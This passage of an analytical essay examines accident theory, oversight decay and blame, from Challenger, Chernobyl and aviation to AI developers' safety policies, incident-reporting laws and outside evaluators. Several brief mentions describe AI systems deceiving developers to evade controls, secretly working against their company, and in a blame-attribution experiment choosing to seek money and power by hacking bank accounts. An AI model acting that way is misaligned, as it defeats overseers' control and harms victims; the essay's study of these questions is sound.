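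Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) write in *Unsafe at any AUC* that research on such organisations shows people can sometimes sustain a strong safety record even with unreliable components. But they warn that managers cannot install a safety culture like an operating system. A navy can stop flying to look for a tool because it has no competitor offering lower prices, and few companies are in that position.

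The researchers also chose their examples for their good records, and the rule of three implies that a good record is compatible with a considerable risk of disaster. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories on the American nuclear arsenal. The arsenal seemed to be a hard case for Perrow's theory, because the military had run it under strict discipline for decades without an accidental nuclear explosion.

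Sagan found many close calls. On 25 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard in Duluth, Minnesota, saw a figure, apparently a bear, climbing the fence of a military base. He shot at it and set off the sabotage alarm, which was connected to other bases. At one in Wisconsin, someone had wired the alarm wrongly, so it sounded the order for fighters with nuclear weapons to take off. An officer stopped them by driving onto the runway and flashing his lights.

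Another of his cases supports Perrow's claim about safeguards. The US Air Force kept a bomber circling near its missile-warning radar at Thule, in Greenland, so that if contact with the base was lost, the crew could report whether the cause was an attack or a technical fault. In January 1968 the bomber caught fire and crashed a few miles from the base with four hydrogen bombs. If it had hit the radar, commanders would have lost contact with both the base and the bomber, as they would have in a Soviet attack.

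None of these events led to a nuclear explosion, so high-reliability researchers can count them as cases in which the last safeguards worked. But according to Sagan, officials often concealed or played down such incidents, which makes it harder to learn from them. His evidence shows that discipline did not prevent surprising combinations of faults, but we can't tell from it how close any of them came to a disaster.

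### What would settle it

Hopkins's more basic objection was that Perrow never defined complexity and coupling well enough for anyone to test the theory. Shaba also calls the ratings subjective, and disputes Perrow's rating of chemical plants as tightly coupled, pointing out that engineers build buffers into them. If a theorist can rate a technology after seeing its accidents, no accident record will contradict the theory.

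One remedy is to have people rate the technologies without knowing their accident records. Frederick Wolf did something like this in 2001 when he scored American oil refineries for complexity and found that the more complex ones had more chemical releases. That supports Perrow, though a complex refinery also has more equipment that can leak. A better test would compare refineries of similar size and equally good management. If the complex ones still had serious accidents much more often, management could not be the whole explanation.

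Examining the history of each disaster would also help. A true normal accident should involve a combination of failures that no one had seen or predicted. If investigators keep finding that someone had described the danger beforehand, as at Three Mile Island, better organisations could have prevented these accidents. Kroll and colleagues say that closer examination of famous catastrophes reveals this. Perrow himself later described Bhopal, Chernobyl and the Challenger shuttle disaster as failures of management rather than normal accidents. As with kicks on oil wells, though, we would also have to count the warnings that were not followed by a disaster.

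On present evidence, pure normal accidents seem to be rare among the famous disasters. Most of these disasters seem to have happened because organisations mishandled dangers that someone understood. The high-reliability researchers showed that some organisations can do better, but they did not show that many can, or that those organisations can keep doing so for fifty years.

### How safe practice decays

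The sociologist Diane Vaughan gave the best-known explanation of how competent people come to accept a danger. She spent years studying why NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger on 28 January 1986. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets. The night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, warned that the seals might fail in the freezing weather. Managers overruled them. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into the flight, and all seven astronauts died.

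Vaughan argued that shuttle managers came to accept O-ring damage gradually, rather than knowingly risking lives to keep to a schedule. The design was not supposed to allow any damage, but hot gas had damaged an O-ring as early as the second shuttle flight, in 1981. Engineers studied the damage, calculated that there was still a margin of safety and approved the next flight. When worse damage appeared, they compared it with what they had already accepted. Vaughan called this the *normalisation of deviance*, in which people repeatedly get away with departing from a standard until the departure becomes the new standard. This can happen without anyone breaking a rule, because each decision goes through the proper review.

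According to Barkett and colleagues, the burden of proof at NASA had also shifted. The agency once required engineers to show that a launch was safe, but by 1986 those who wanted to delay had to show that it was unsafe. The Thiokol engineers could not meet that standard because, although their worry was well-founded, they had only patchy data on cold launches.

The shuttle's earlier flights were much weaker evidence of safety than they seemed. Challenger was lost on the programme's 25th flight, and by the rule of three, 24 flights without a disaster were compatible with a risk as high as about 12% per flight. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the presidential commission on the accident, reported that NASA's managers put the risk at about 1 in 100,000, while engineers gave figures closer to 1 in 100. The shuttle eventually flew 135 times and had two disasters, the second being the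 loss of Columbia in 2003. NASA had reorganised its safety work after Challenger, but it fell back into the same habit and, in the years before Columbia was lost, came to treat pieces of foam hitting the shuttle as a maintenance problem.

The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen described a more general process in 1997. He pictured an organisation moving within a space with three edges. It goes bankrupt if it crosses the first, its staff have more work than they can bear if it crosses the second, and it has an accident if it crosses the third. Managers push it away from the first edge by cutting costs, and staff push it away from the second by finding easier ways to work. Both move it toward the third, which nobody can see clearly until the organisation crosses it.

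Layers of protection make it even harder to see how close a plant is to an accident. If a plant has four safeguards and the maintenance team neglects one, nothing happens, so the neglect looks like a sensible saving. Another team may neglect a second safeguard for its own reasons, without knowing about the first. Each decision may be reasonable given what that team knows. Drift of this kind would explain why so much of the Bhopal plant's safety equipment was out of order at once.

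The two accounts suggest different remedies. If the problem is that engineers reinterpret bad news, it may help to have someone outside the project judge each anomaly against the original standard. If the problem is cost, the outsider also needs the power to make the company spend money. Kroll and colleagues point out that an official critic achieves little if everyone treats the criticism as a formality. NASA launched even though Thiokol's engineers had objected through the proper channels.

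### Is decay an excuse for the technology?

People who defend a technology after a disaster often say that its operators or regulator had grown lax. Opponents reply that operators and regulators usually do, so a realistic estimate of the technology's danger has to account for this.

Suppose, using the invented plant risks, that a good operator of the hazardous technology is careful in nine years out of ten (a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000) and careless in the tenth (1 in 100). The average yearly risk is then about 11 in 10,000, and more than 90% of it comes from the careless years. Judging the technology by the careful years alone would underestimate the risk by a factor of about 11. With the benign technology, the same lapses raise the average to only about 1 in 92,000.

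An operator who is lax with a hazardous technology would be just as lax with a wind farm, so laxity is not a property of the technology. But how much harm a lapse does depends heavily on the technology, and a government choosing between technologies should count that harm against the hazardous one. The people who lapsed are still to blame even if their lapses were predictable, just as we punish burglars although burglary is predictable.

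The defenders' one good reply is that the decay of oversight varies, and some industries have kept it low for decades. If an industry can show that its oversight works, it is unfair to blame its technology for the laxity of badly supervised operators elsewhere. A promise of better oversight in the future deserves much less credit.

### What oversight has achieved

After Three Mile Island, American nuclear companies made a serious attempt to make their plants safer through oversight. In December 1979 they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), an inspection body that they fund. Its teams, which include staff from other companies' plants, visit each plant about every two years and grade it. Chief executives learn each other's grades, and a bad grade can raise a plant's insurance premiums. The companies had a strong motive to police one another because a meltdown at any of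 them could have turned the public against them all.

In 2010 James Ellis, then head of INPO, gave the presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon spill some figures on American reactors. In the early 1980s a typical reactor had about seven automatic emergency shutdowns a year and produced 63% of its maximum output. By 2010 it usually had none and produced 91%. The plants became safer and more productive at the same time, which is a problem for a simple reading of Rasmussen. Unexpected shutdowns are expensive, so cost pressure gave operators some reason to improve safety.

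INPO doesn't deserve all the credit, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the government regulator, also tightened its rules after 1979, and engineers learned from experience. American power reactors have run for roughly 4,500 reactor-years since Three Mile Island without a meltdown. By the rule of three, the 95% upper limit on the risk is about 1 in 1,500 per reactor per year. For a country with about 100 reactors, that still allows a meltdown about every 15 years.

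There was also at least one alarming failure, at Davis-Besse. In March 2002, workers found that leaking acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel. Only a lining about a centimetre thick still held in the pressure. NRC staff had wanted the plant to shut down for an inspection by the end of 2001, but the regulator let it run until February. The NRC's own inspector general found that the agency had done so in large part to spare the company the cost. Two layers of oversight had missed or tolerated the leak for years, even though one of them existed because of an accident that an earlier incident at Davis-Besse had foreshadowed.

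Airlines provide better statistics because they make millions of flights. In the late 1990s American airlines, manufacturers and their regulator, the FAA, began pooling data to find dangers before they caused crashes. The FAA credits this work with cutting the risk of death by 83% in a decade. American passenger airlines had no major fatal crashes between February 2009 and January 2025, though accidents killed two passengers in that time.

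Staff reports also helped make aviation safer. Wei and Heim (2026) call the Aviation Safety Reporting System the gold standard for voluntary reporting in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*. Pilots and others can report mistakes and near misses confidentially to NASA, which does not regulate airlines, so they have less reason to fear punishment.

The long run without a major crash ended on 29 January 2025, when an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport and killed 67 people. The NTSB then found in existing records that helicopters and airliners near the airport had passed within about a nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other 15,214 times between October 2021 and December 2024. Air traffic control, one of the original high-reliability organisations, already had plenty of data on this danger,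 so recording near misses evidently isn't enough if everyone gets used to them.

Barkett and colleagues report that the same regulator, the FAA, also let Boeing employees do much of the safety analysis for the 737 MAX on its behalf, and that FAA managers overruled their own engineers. American aviation had perhaps the best oversight of any hazardous industry, yet that oversight still got worse in places. So good oversight can cut accidents enormously for a long time, but someone has to keep checking the overseers. Having a regulator guarantees little if the industry captures it, as happened with nuclear power in Japan.

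### AI developers and drift

Barkett and colleagues think that AI developers show every sign of the same decay. Competition makes safety work look like delay, and each model released without disaster makes the next easier to approve. Safety staff may be unable to influence release decisions. Developers also largely write, carry out and enforce their own safety policies, as Boeing did with its checks.

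They admit that this evidence is also consistent with organisations learning under difficult conditions. Vaughan could trace the drift at NASA because the disaster had made its files available, and nobody has comparable files from an AI developer. But they propose a useful test that someone could run now, using developers' public revisions to their safety policies. The policies should change after new information about risk if developers are learning, and loosen after a competitor acts if they are drifting.

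Kroll and colleagues object to treating AI as so novel that old lessons don't apply. They complain that developers take a model's good scores on safety tests as proof that the whole system is safe, although accidents often happen when every part works as intended. That complaint seems right. They also reject talk of risk "from AI" itself and locate the danger in the organisations and settings around it. But this rules out in advance the possibility that some models would be dangerous in anybody's hands, and whether that is so depends on evidence about the models.

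If developers do drift, outsiders won't notice unless they hear about the small failures. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, allows 72 hours. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, and a voluntary code sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm.

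Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, find that these laws mostly count an event as an incident only once it has caused harm. Under SB 53, the theft of a model counts only if physical harm follows, and a catastrophe means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The main exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, which counts even if no one is hurt. The EU's definition also depends on harm, though the code calls for signatories to report serious cybersecurity breaches as well.

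Gomez and colleagues contrast this with public health, where countries must report a single case of smallpox at once, before anyone knows whether it will spread. They also note that SB 53 assesses each incident separately, so a hundred small failures with a common cause might never trigger a report. The equivalent of the stuck valve at Davis-Besse, which damaged nothing, would probably go unreported.

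Simply widening the duty to report may achieve less than hoped. Wei and Heim suggest that few systems succeed at both punishment and learning, because fear of punishment discourages people from reporting. Aviation has a separate system for each. Under the AI laws, reports go to governments that can impose fines, and no AI equivalent of NASA's confidential reporting system is in general use yet.

### Assessors inside the companies

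Reports contain only what a developer has noticed and chosen to disclose. In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI also let outside assessors into their offices. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to be accountable but can't publish everything, because some information would help attackers or competitors. Instead, evaluators see that information and publish their conclusions.

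According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic compares the six independent evaluators it is hosting to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. One difference is that a bank can't choose its examiners or send them away.

Six METR employees now have desks, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that they can't access customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions. METR may criticise those redactions publicly without revealing the redacted material. Other evaluators have weaker terms. For example, SecureBio, a non-profit reviewing Anthropic's work on biological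 and chemical weapons, needs the company's approval to publish.

OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on 16 November. The terms are narrower than the "employee-like access" that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September.

| Assessor at OpenAI | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether safeguards would notice | Four months; needs OpenAI's approval to talk to some staff |
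| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run; a wider study of monitoring awaits agreement |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, but will publish some findings |

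The terms for Apollo's reports illustrate the difficulty of oversight. According to the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo verifies it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

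That is a reasonable protection against rumour but a poor one against drift. At NASA, the most important evidence was the concerns engineers shared with one another before a launch. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, as saying that none of OpenAI's assessors can read its internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to more staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. thezvi adds that none of the four assessors has the job of checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

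Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that an investigation is not truly independent if the company has the final say over much of what investigators examine. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.) Some company control is hard to avoid, however. Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026) reports that in September OpenAI also asked for time to fix problems before assessors publish them, which is plainly sensible when the problem is a security hole.

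Oversight can be useful despite secrecy. INPO keeps its inspection reports confidential too, but its inspectors can look at the whole plant, they return every couple of years, and they are backed by a regulator that can close the plant. Most nuclear companies in the 1980s also sold electricity in separate regions, so they could share what they knew without losing customers. AI developers compete for the same customers, and Anthropic withholds the design of its models from METR partly because METR's staff may also work with other companies.

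*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines four levels of assurance for judging such arrangements, from audits that rely heavily on what the company says to audits that could rule out significant deception. In January 2026 it placed the best existing practice at the lowest level and recommended the second for the leading developers in the near term. METR's access at Anthropic looks like a step toward that second level, which requires more private information and a view of the company as a whole. OpenAI's pilots mostly examine particular models and tests. Brundage and colleagues say the top two levels are not yet feasible, so even a favourable report from a good assessor cannot yet rule out that the company has hidden something important.

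## Why do verdicts on the same disaster differ and change?

Outside experts who depend on an operator's evidence can blame the wrong thing. This happened after a reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) asked its safety advisory group, INSAG, to explain the accident. INSAG's *Summary Report on the Post-Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (INSAG-1, 1986) mainly blamed the plant's staff. Its later report, *The Chernobyl Accident* (INSAG-7, 1992), moved much of the blame to the reactor's design.

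### A reactor that sped up when it boiled

In a reactor, splitting uranium atoms release neutrons, which split more atoms once something has slowed them down. In most Western reactors the cooling water slows them, so the chain reaction stops if the water boils away. The Chernobyl design, the RBMK, used graphite to slow the neutrons, and its water mainly absorbed them, which held the reaction back. When the water turned to steam, it absorbed fewer neutrons, so the power rose and more water boiled. Hotter fuel weakens the reaction, which kept this feedback in check at full power but not below about 20% of full power.

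Operators controlled the power with 211 neutron-absorbing rods, and an emergency button sent the rods into the core to stop the reaction. But most rods had a length of graphite hanging below the absorbing part. When a rod was fully raised, the graphite sat in the middle of the core with 1.25 metres of water beneath it. As the rod came down, the graphite first displaced that water. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so the power at the bottom of the core briefly rose. If nearly all the rods started from the top, pressing the emergency button could increase the reactor's power for the first few seconds.

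The rules required operators to shut down the reactor if the equivalent of only 15 rods remained in the core. The staff thought this limit was meant to keep the power even across a core nearly 12 metres wide, and did not know that the emergency shutdown also depended on it. They also had no gauge for the number, which a computer some 50 metres from the control desk took 10 to 15 minutes to calculate.

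### The test

On 25 April the staff of Unit 4 began reducing power for maintenance and planned to run a test while they did so. They wanted to know whether a turbine that had lost its steam could power the water pumps as it coasted to a stop, until the emergency diesel generators started. The plan called for the reactor to produce at least 700 megawatts of heat, compared with 3,200 at full power. But the grid needed electricity, so the reactor stayed at half power until late evening (Nuclear Engineering International).

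Soon after midnight the power fell almost to zero while the staff were switching between control systems. Xenon, a by-product that absorbs neutrons, was building up in the core, and the operators had to pull out more and more control rods to raise the power again. By 1 a.m. they had reached only 200 megawatts, and they went ahead with the test. The equivalent of six to eight rods remained in the core.

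At 1:23:04 the operators at Chernobyl cut off the steam to the turbine. Thirty-six seconds later an operator pressed the emergency button. The power surged within about three seconds, and then explosions destroyed the reactor. Thirty-one plant workers and emergency responders died in the first few months, and the authorities evacuated 135,000 people.

### The first account and the second

The Soviet Union gave the first official explanation of the Chernobyl accident at a meeting in Vienna four months later. Its delegation's report, *The Accident at the Chernobyl' Nuclear Power Plant and Its Consequences* (Abagyan, Asmolov and colleagues, 1986), lists the staff's "most dangerous violations" in a table. It gives the prime cause as "an extremely improbable combination of violations" by the staff.

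INSAG had about a week after the meeting to write its own report. It worked from the Soviet documents, with Soviet experts on hand, and found their account "entirely plausible". It placed the root cause in the "human element", though it also said that the design had amplified the operators' errors and warned that some details would probably prove wrong.

By 1992 INSAG had withdrawn or weakened most of the specific charges.

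| Charge against the staff in 1986 | INSAG's view in 1992 |
|---|---|
| They ran the reactor below 700 megawatts, which the rules forbade | No such rule existed, though there should have been one |
| They ran all eight main pumps, some of them too fast | No rule forbade using eight, but some did exceed their flow limits |
| They switched off the emergency cooling | The chief engineer had authorised it, and it did not affect the accident |
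| They blocked an automatic shutdown that would have saved the reactor | The rules required this at low power, and the shutdown might have destroyed the reactor sooner |
| They left too few rods in the core | True, and more dangerous than INSAG had realised in 1986 |

Even then the experts did not fully agree. A Soviet commission, whose report INSAG printed as an annex, still counted switching off the emergency cooling as a breach of the rules.

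The most important new information was the flaw in the rods, which the Soviet delegation had not explained in Vienna. Some foreign analysts found that steam alone hardly accounted for such a violent surge, and looked for another mechanism. Soviet experts acknowledged the flaw publicly in 1987. INSAG still could not say for certain what had started the surge, but thought inserting the rods had probably been decisive.

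The designers had known about the problem for years. A 1975 accident at a reactor of the same type in Leningrad had revealed major weaknesses, but the staff at Chernobyl did not know what had happened there or why. In 1983 the rod flaw was discovered at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania. The chief designer told the other plants and promised changes, but made none, and nobody explained to the operators what the flaw meant for an emergency shutdown. Yet the Soviet experts said in Vienna that nothing in 100 reactor-years of experience counted as a precursor. The stuck valve at Davis-Besse before Three Mile Island was a similar case, except that at Chernobyl the designers had the warning and also controlled the first explanation.

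INSAG still faulted the operators. It held that they had broken the rule on rods and should have known not to leave almost all the rods in positions that prevented a quick shutdown. It criticized them most harshly for changing the test on the spot, although they knew the reactor was in a very different condition from the one they had planned for.

### Dyatlov's objection

Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer, had drawn up the test programme and was in the control room that night. He suffered severe radiation injuries and spent nearly four years in prison. In a 1995 article in Nuclear Engineering International, he argued that INSAG was still blaming the staff for the designers' mistakes.

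Dyatlov said he had written 700 megawatts into the programme only because he expected to be checking some valves that needed that much steam. The regulations allowed 200 megawatts, and he accepted that level because it was enough for the test. No alarm sounded beforehand, and the operator calmly pressed the button to shut down the reactor once the work was finished. Dyatlov asked how the staff could have known of the danger, "by smell, or touch?"

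He accepted that the staff had let the margin fall from 15 rods to eight without noticing. But he calculated that the missing seven rods had added only about a twentieth to the steam effect, which was already large enough to cause an explosion.

INSAG had already answered the argument that no rule forbade the low power. In its view, the staff had changed the plan because they could not get the reactor to the intended level, and they should have stopped to find out what that meant. Dyatlov denied that they had been unable to go higher. INSAG's answer is still a good one, because departing from an experiment's plan is a reason for caution whether or not it breaks a rule. Dyatlov's calculation also leaves out that withdrawing the rods, besides strengthening the steam effect, put them where they were slowest to stop the reaction and where the graphite did most harm.

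So the staff had good reason to stop the test, but they could not reasonably have expected the emergency button to blow up the reactor. A more careful crew would probably have avoided the explosion that night, as would the same crew with a better reactor. Chernobyl therefore belongs in the same row of the substitution test as the boiler valve that needed cleaning every week.

The design matters more for predicting the next accident. The Soviet commission described how something similar could have happened without any mistake by the staff. If a fault had triggered an automatic reduction from full power to 200 or 300 megawatts, the reactor could have started with the equivalent of 26 control rods in the core, which was permitted. About an hour later, xenon could have reduced that to fewer than 15, and any attempt to shut down could then have had the same result. Imprisoning the Chernobyl staff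 did not make the 14 other RBMKs that the Soviet Union had brought into operation any safer.

The Soviet authorities evidently understood this. Near the end of the report that blamed the staff, Abagyan and colleagues said that every RBMK would now keep all its rods at least 1.2 metres inside the core. They explained, in very technical language, that this would stop the reaction from increasing at the bottom as the rods came down. Engineers also added absorbers and enriched the fuel to weaken the steam effect. According to Lederman's *Nuclear Safety Aspects*, they later removed the water columns below the rods and made the rods move faster.

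A reader in 1986 would have come closer to the truth by studying the list of repairs instead of the table of violations, and some people did. The Los Angeles Times' *Chernobyl Design Flaws Made Accident Worse, Soviet Report Concedes* appeared before the Vienna meeting began and quoted nuclear analysts who already considered the steam effect decisive. But because nobody had told them about the rods, the same analysts still called human error the overriding cause.

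### Who holds the evidence

Nikolai Steinberg, a former chief engineer at Chernobyl who had joined the Soviet nuclear regulator, led the commission behind the new findings. He told Nuclear Engineering International that the design bureau and its scientific supervisor, the Kurchatov Institute, refused to hand over the reactor's recorded data. His team found the data in the files of the criminal case, which the Supreme Court kept in a separate room because the papers were radioactive.

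According to Steinberg, the Kurchatov Institute considered 13 possible explanations in May and June 1986 and confirmed only one, the rod flaw combined with the steam effect. It then prepared the report for Vienna. The Politburo, the Communist Party's leadership, had also privately concluded that the designers had made crude errors. Steinberg does not know why the government told the world something else. He assumes the ministry responsible for the designers persuaded the government to protect the reputation of the Soviet nuclear industry.

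Steinberg had an interest too, since he had worked at the plant and now worked for the regulator. But the designers' institutes signed a second Soviet report in 1991, which he says reached essentially the same conclusions. An admission of fault, whether by designers or operators, is stronger evidence than an accusation from the other side.

The party under suspicion often holds the records. Union Carbide's claim of sabotage at Bhopal rested on work by its own consultants, and anyone investigating the July 2026 attack has to rely largely on OpenAI's records. Such accounts can be true, but an outsider has reason to ask what the operator would have had to disclose to change the verdict, and whether anyone could have forced it to disclose that.

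### Where the questions stop

Honest investigators with the same evidence can still disagree, because they can always ask "why?" again. The Chernobyl reactor exploded because its power surged. The power surged because the operators had withdrawn too many control rods and the rods had a flaw. The flaw remained because the designers did not fix it. The Soviet Union depended on this design, in Steinberg's account, because its factories could not produce enough pressure vessels for a different type of reactor, and the government wanted nuclear power so that it could export more oil and gas.

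All these answers may be true, but an investigator who stops at the rods blames the operators, while one who stops at the factories blames Soviet economic planning. *Unreliable numbers* notes that the search typically stops at a human operator. Jens Rasmussen, who described how organisations drift toward accidents, thought investigators tend to stop when they run out of information, reach something familiar, or find something they know how to fix. A careless operator meets the last two conditions, because carelessness is a familiar explanation and replacing the operator is an easy fix.

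An explanation can also trace causes too far back. *How Metaphors of Organizational Accidents and Their Graphical Representations Can Guide* notes that Chernobyl can be interpreted in the context of the Soviet Union's collapse, but warns that such explanations may leave nobody accountable. A sensible place to stop is where somebody could have acted differently and somebody in the same position could do so next time. At Chernobyl that includes the control room, the design bureau and the regulator, but probably not the history of the Siberian oil fields.

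Which causes an inquiry treats as fixable depends on who commissioned it. The Soviet government could punish a few engineers more easily than it could do without its RBMK reactors, which produced about half of its nuclear electricity. The IAEA serves countries with many kinds of reactor, and in 1986 its advisers recommended better training, audits and constant awareness of danger, lessons they called valuable for all types. A finding about graphite on Soviet control rods would have been of little use to France. Western nuclear companies also had reason to welcome the first account, because it let them reassure the public about their own plants.

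INSAG-1 also introduced the term "safety culture". INSAG first applied it mainly to the people operating plants, but by 1992 was also applying it to designers, manufacturers and regulators. Because the term can cover everyone from a control-room operator to a government minister, it was easy to shift the blame without retracting the original lesson.

But official inquiries don't always single out individuals. *Healthcare scandals and the failings of doctors* reviewed inquiries into medical scandals and found that most concentrated on local organisations and the wider system, even when they were investigating wrongdoing by particular people. This may be because courts and professional bodies can deal with the individuals, while the government that sets up an inquiry expects recommendations for reform.

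### Blaming people, and knowing how it ended

Investigators and the public also share a tendency to blame individuals. *Creating European guidelines for Chiropractic Incident Reporting and Learning Systems (CIRLS)* summarises the psychologist James Reason's view that this is easier and more satisfying than blaming institutions. The human-factors researcher Richard Holden made a similar case in a 2009 review, *People or Systems?* He found that official investigators had attributed nearly all of 27 major American airline accidents largely to the flight crew. In about four-fifths of the accidents, they cited only human causes.

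Those figures alone do not prove bias, because crews might really have caused most of the crashes. To show bias, an experimenter has to keep the facts the same and change something that should not matter.

People tend to see an outcome as more predictable once they know it happened, which is called *hindsight bias*. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff tested this in 1975 with an obscure war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. People who read a description of the conflict without its result gave the British about a 34% chance of having won. Those who read the same description and also learned that the British had won put the chance at 57%.

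Hindsight bias can make a reasonable decision look negligent. In a 1995 experiment, Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski asked people whether a city should pay for a bridge operator to guard against floods, and 24% thought the precaution necessary. When other participants learned that the city had decided against it and a flood had followed, 57% found the city negligent.

A related error, *outcome bias*, is to judge a decision by how badly it turned out. Robert Caplan and colleagues showed 112 anaesthetists 21 cases in which patients came to harm. They wrote two versions of each case, identical except that the injury was temporary in one and permanent in the other. Changing a temporary injury to a permanent one cut the share of reviewers who called the care appropriate by 31 percentage points. Evidently, even specialists judging their own field are not well protected against this bias.

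At Chernobyl, hindsight makes the staff look worse than they were. We now know 200 megawatts was especially dangerous, but most people would expect a reactor to be safer at low power, and the staff had no rule to the contrary. Hindsight may also make the warning from Ignalina look clearer than it was, since engineers apparently believed the conditions for a dangerous surge would never arise. Still, the designers had known about the flaw for more than two years and had written down the restrictions they planned. The best protection against hindsight is to check what people wrote before the accident, and by that standard the case against the designers is stronger.

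### Dividing the blame with a machine

In a study published in 2020, Edmond Awad and colleagues asked people to assign blame for imaginary crashes in which a human and an automated system shared control of a car that killed a pedestrian. When only one of the two made a mistake, people blamed that one more. When both made mistakes, people blamed the machine less than the human. Awad and colleagues feared that juries would therefore be too lenient toward faulty automated cars.

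Those systems mostly steered and braked, but Carro and Lagnado (2026) ran five experiments on AI that can choose its own methods, reported in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*. British and American volunteers read a story in which an AI system hacks bank accounts, then rated from 0 to 100 how much each party had caused the loss. The table gives average ratings from two of the experiments.

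| What happened | Human | AI |
|---|---|---|
| The user told the AI to make money by hacking | 82 | 62 |
| The user told the AI to make money, and the AI chose hacking | 51 | 80 |
| The AI decided for itself to seek money and power, and hacked | 48 | 78 |
| The AI told a human to make money by hacking, and the human did so | 84 | 56 |
| The AI told a human to make money, and the human chose hacking | 93 | 27 |

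When both intended the crime, people held the human more responsible, whichever of them gave the order, which fits Awad's result. When only one chose the crime, people held that one more responsible. But they still gave a user whose AI turned to crime a responsibility rating of 51, compared with only 27 for an AI whose human turned to crime. Carro and Lagnado think people see an AI as less autonomous, and so hold whoever instructs it partly responsible for what it does.

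It made almost no difference whether the AI had chosen only the method or the goal as well. The distinction matters a lot for safety, because a user can avoid giving careless instructions but can't prevent a system from adopting its own goals.

Another experiment added the AI's developer, which had either ignored a safety test showing that the AI could attack banks or never run the test. People rated the developer as highly causal in both cases, and about as causal as the AI when the AI had chosen to hack. Compared with the earlier experiment, adding the developer lowered the ratings of the user but hardly changed those of the AI. So the public doesn't seem to excuse a company because its AI acted on its own.

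In the last experiment, Carro and Lagnado described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. The user gave the same innocent instruction as before, but their rating fell from 51 to 25. If that result holds, an account that lists more technical components may make the human look less responsible, even when the human's actions are the same.

However, Carro and Lagnado recruited the volunteers for these experiments separately, and the later groups were on average at least seven years older than those in the earlier experiment. Some of the differences between experiments may come from the people rather than the stories. The stories also stated plainly what everyone had done and known, which investigators have to argue about after a real accident.

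### One failure or a whole industry

People also judge how far a failure reflects on others of the same kind. In 13 experiments with 3,724 participants, published in 2023 as *Algorithmic Transference*, Chiara Longoni and colleagues told people about a mistake in government work, such as deciding on benefits, made by either an AI system or a person. Participants were more inclined to expect the same failure from another AI system than from another person. The researchers also found that people see AI systems as more similar to each other than humans are.

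*The AI Double Standard*, a 2024 study by Aikaterina Manoli and colleagues, had more mixed results. In its first experiment, with 720 people, an assistant's immoral behaviour damaged opinions of all assistants of that kind, about equally for chatbots and humans. In the second, with 684 people, the wrongdoer had a name and was identified only as an AI or a human. Its behaviour damaged opinions of other AIs but not of other humans.

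Generalising from one machine to others is sometimes correct. The flaw at Ignalina was present in every RBMK, while the decisions of one night shift at Chernobyl were weaker evidence about crews elsewhere. Copies of one AI model also share their faults, but two different systems do not necessarily share a fault just because people call both of them AI.

Share prices can show how investors expect customers to behave after a disaster, while surveys record what people say. After an air crash, passengers who blame the airline will book with its rivals, and those who have become afraid of flying will stay at home. The rivals' shares should therefore rise if investors expect blame for the airline to outweigh fear of flying, and fall if they expect the opposite.

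An airline's shares usually lose little value after a fatal crash. Severin Borenstein and Martin Zimmerman found in 1988 that the average loss for American airlines was about 1%. Looking only at the average change for rivals can be misleading, because gains from passengers who switch airlines may cancel out losses from those who are afraid to fly.

Jean-Claude Bosch, Woodrow Eckard and Vijay Singal separated the two effects in 1998 by comparing routes. A rival that flies many of the same routes can pick up the airline's former passengers, but one that flies elsewhere can only lose from a general fear of flying. They found that rivals tended to gain if their routes overlapped a lot with the airline's and lose if they overlapped little. Passengers, or at least the investors trying to predict their behavior, apparently blamed both the airline and flying itself.

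Neither study shows who was right, since investors may correctly predict an unfair reaction. The comparison by routes also can't distinguish fear of flying in general from fear of a particular aircraft. That would require comparing rivals that fly the same model with rivals that don't.

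## How does the law tell a dangerous activity from careless conduct?

Passengers can blame both an airline and flying itself, but a court has to decide whether a particular defendant must pay. What the victim must prove depends on the kind of claim. In American law, four kinds matter most here, and each roughly matches a different view of what went wrong.

### Four kinds of claim

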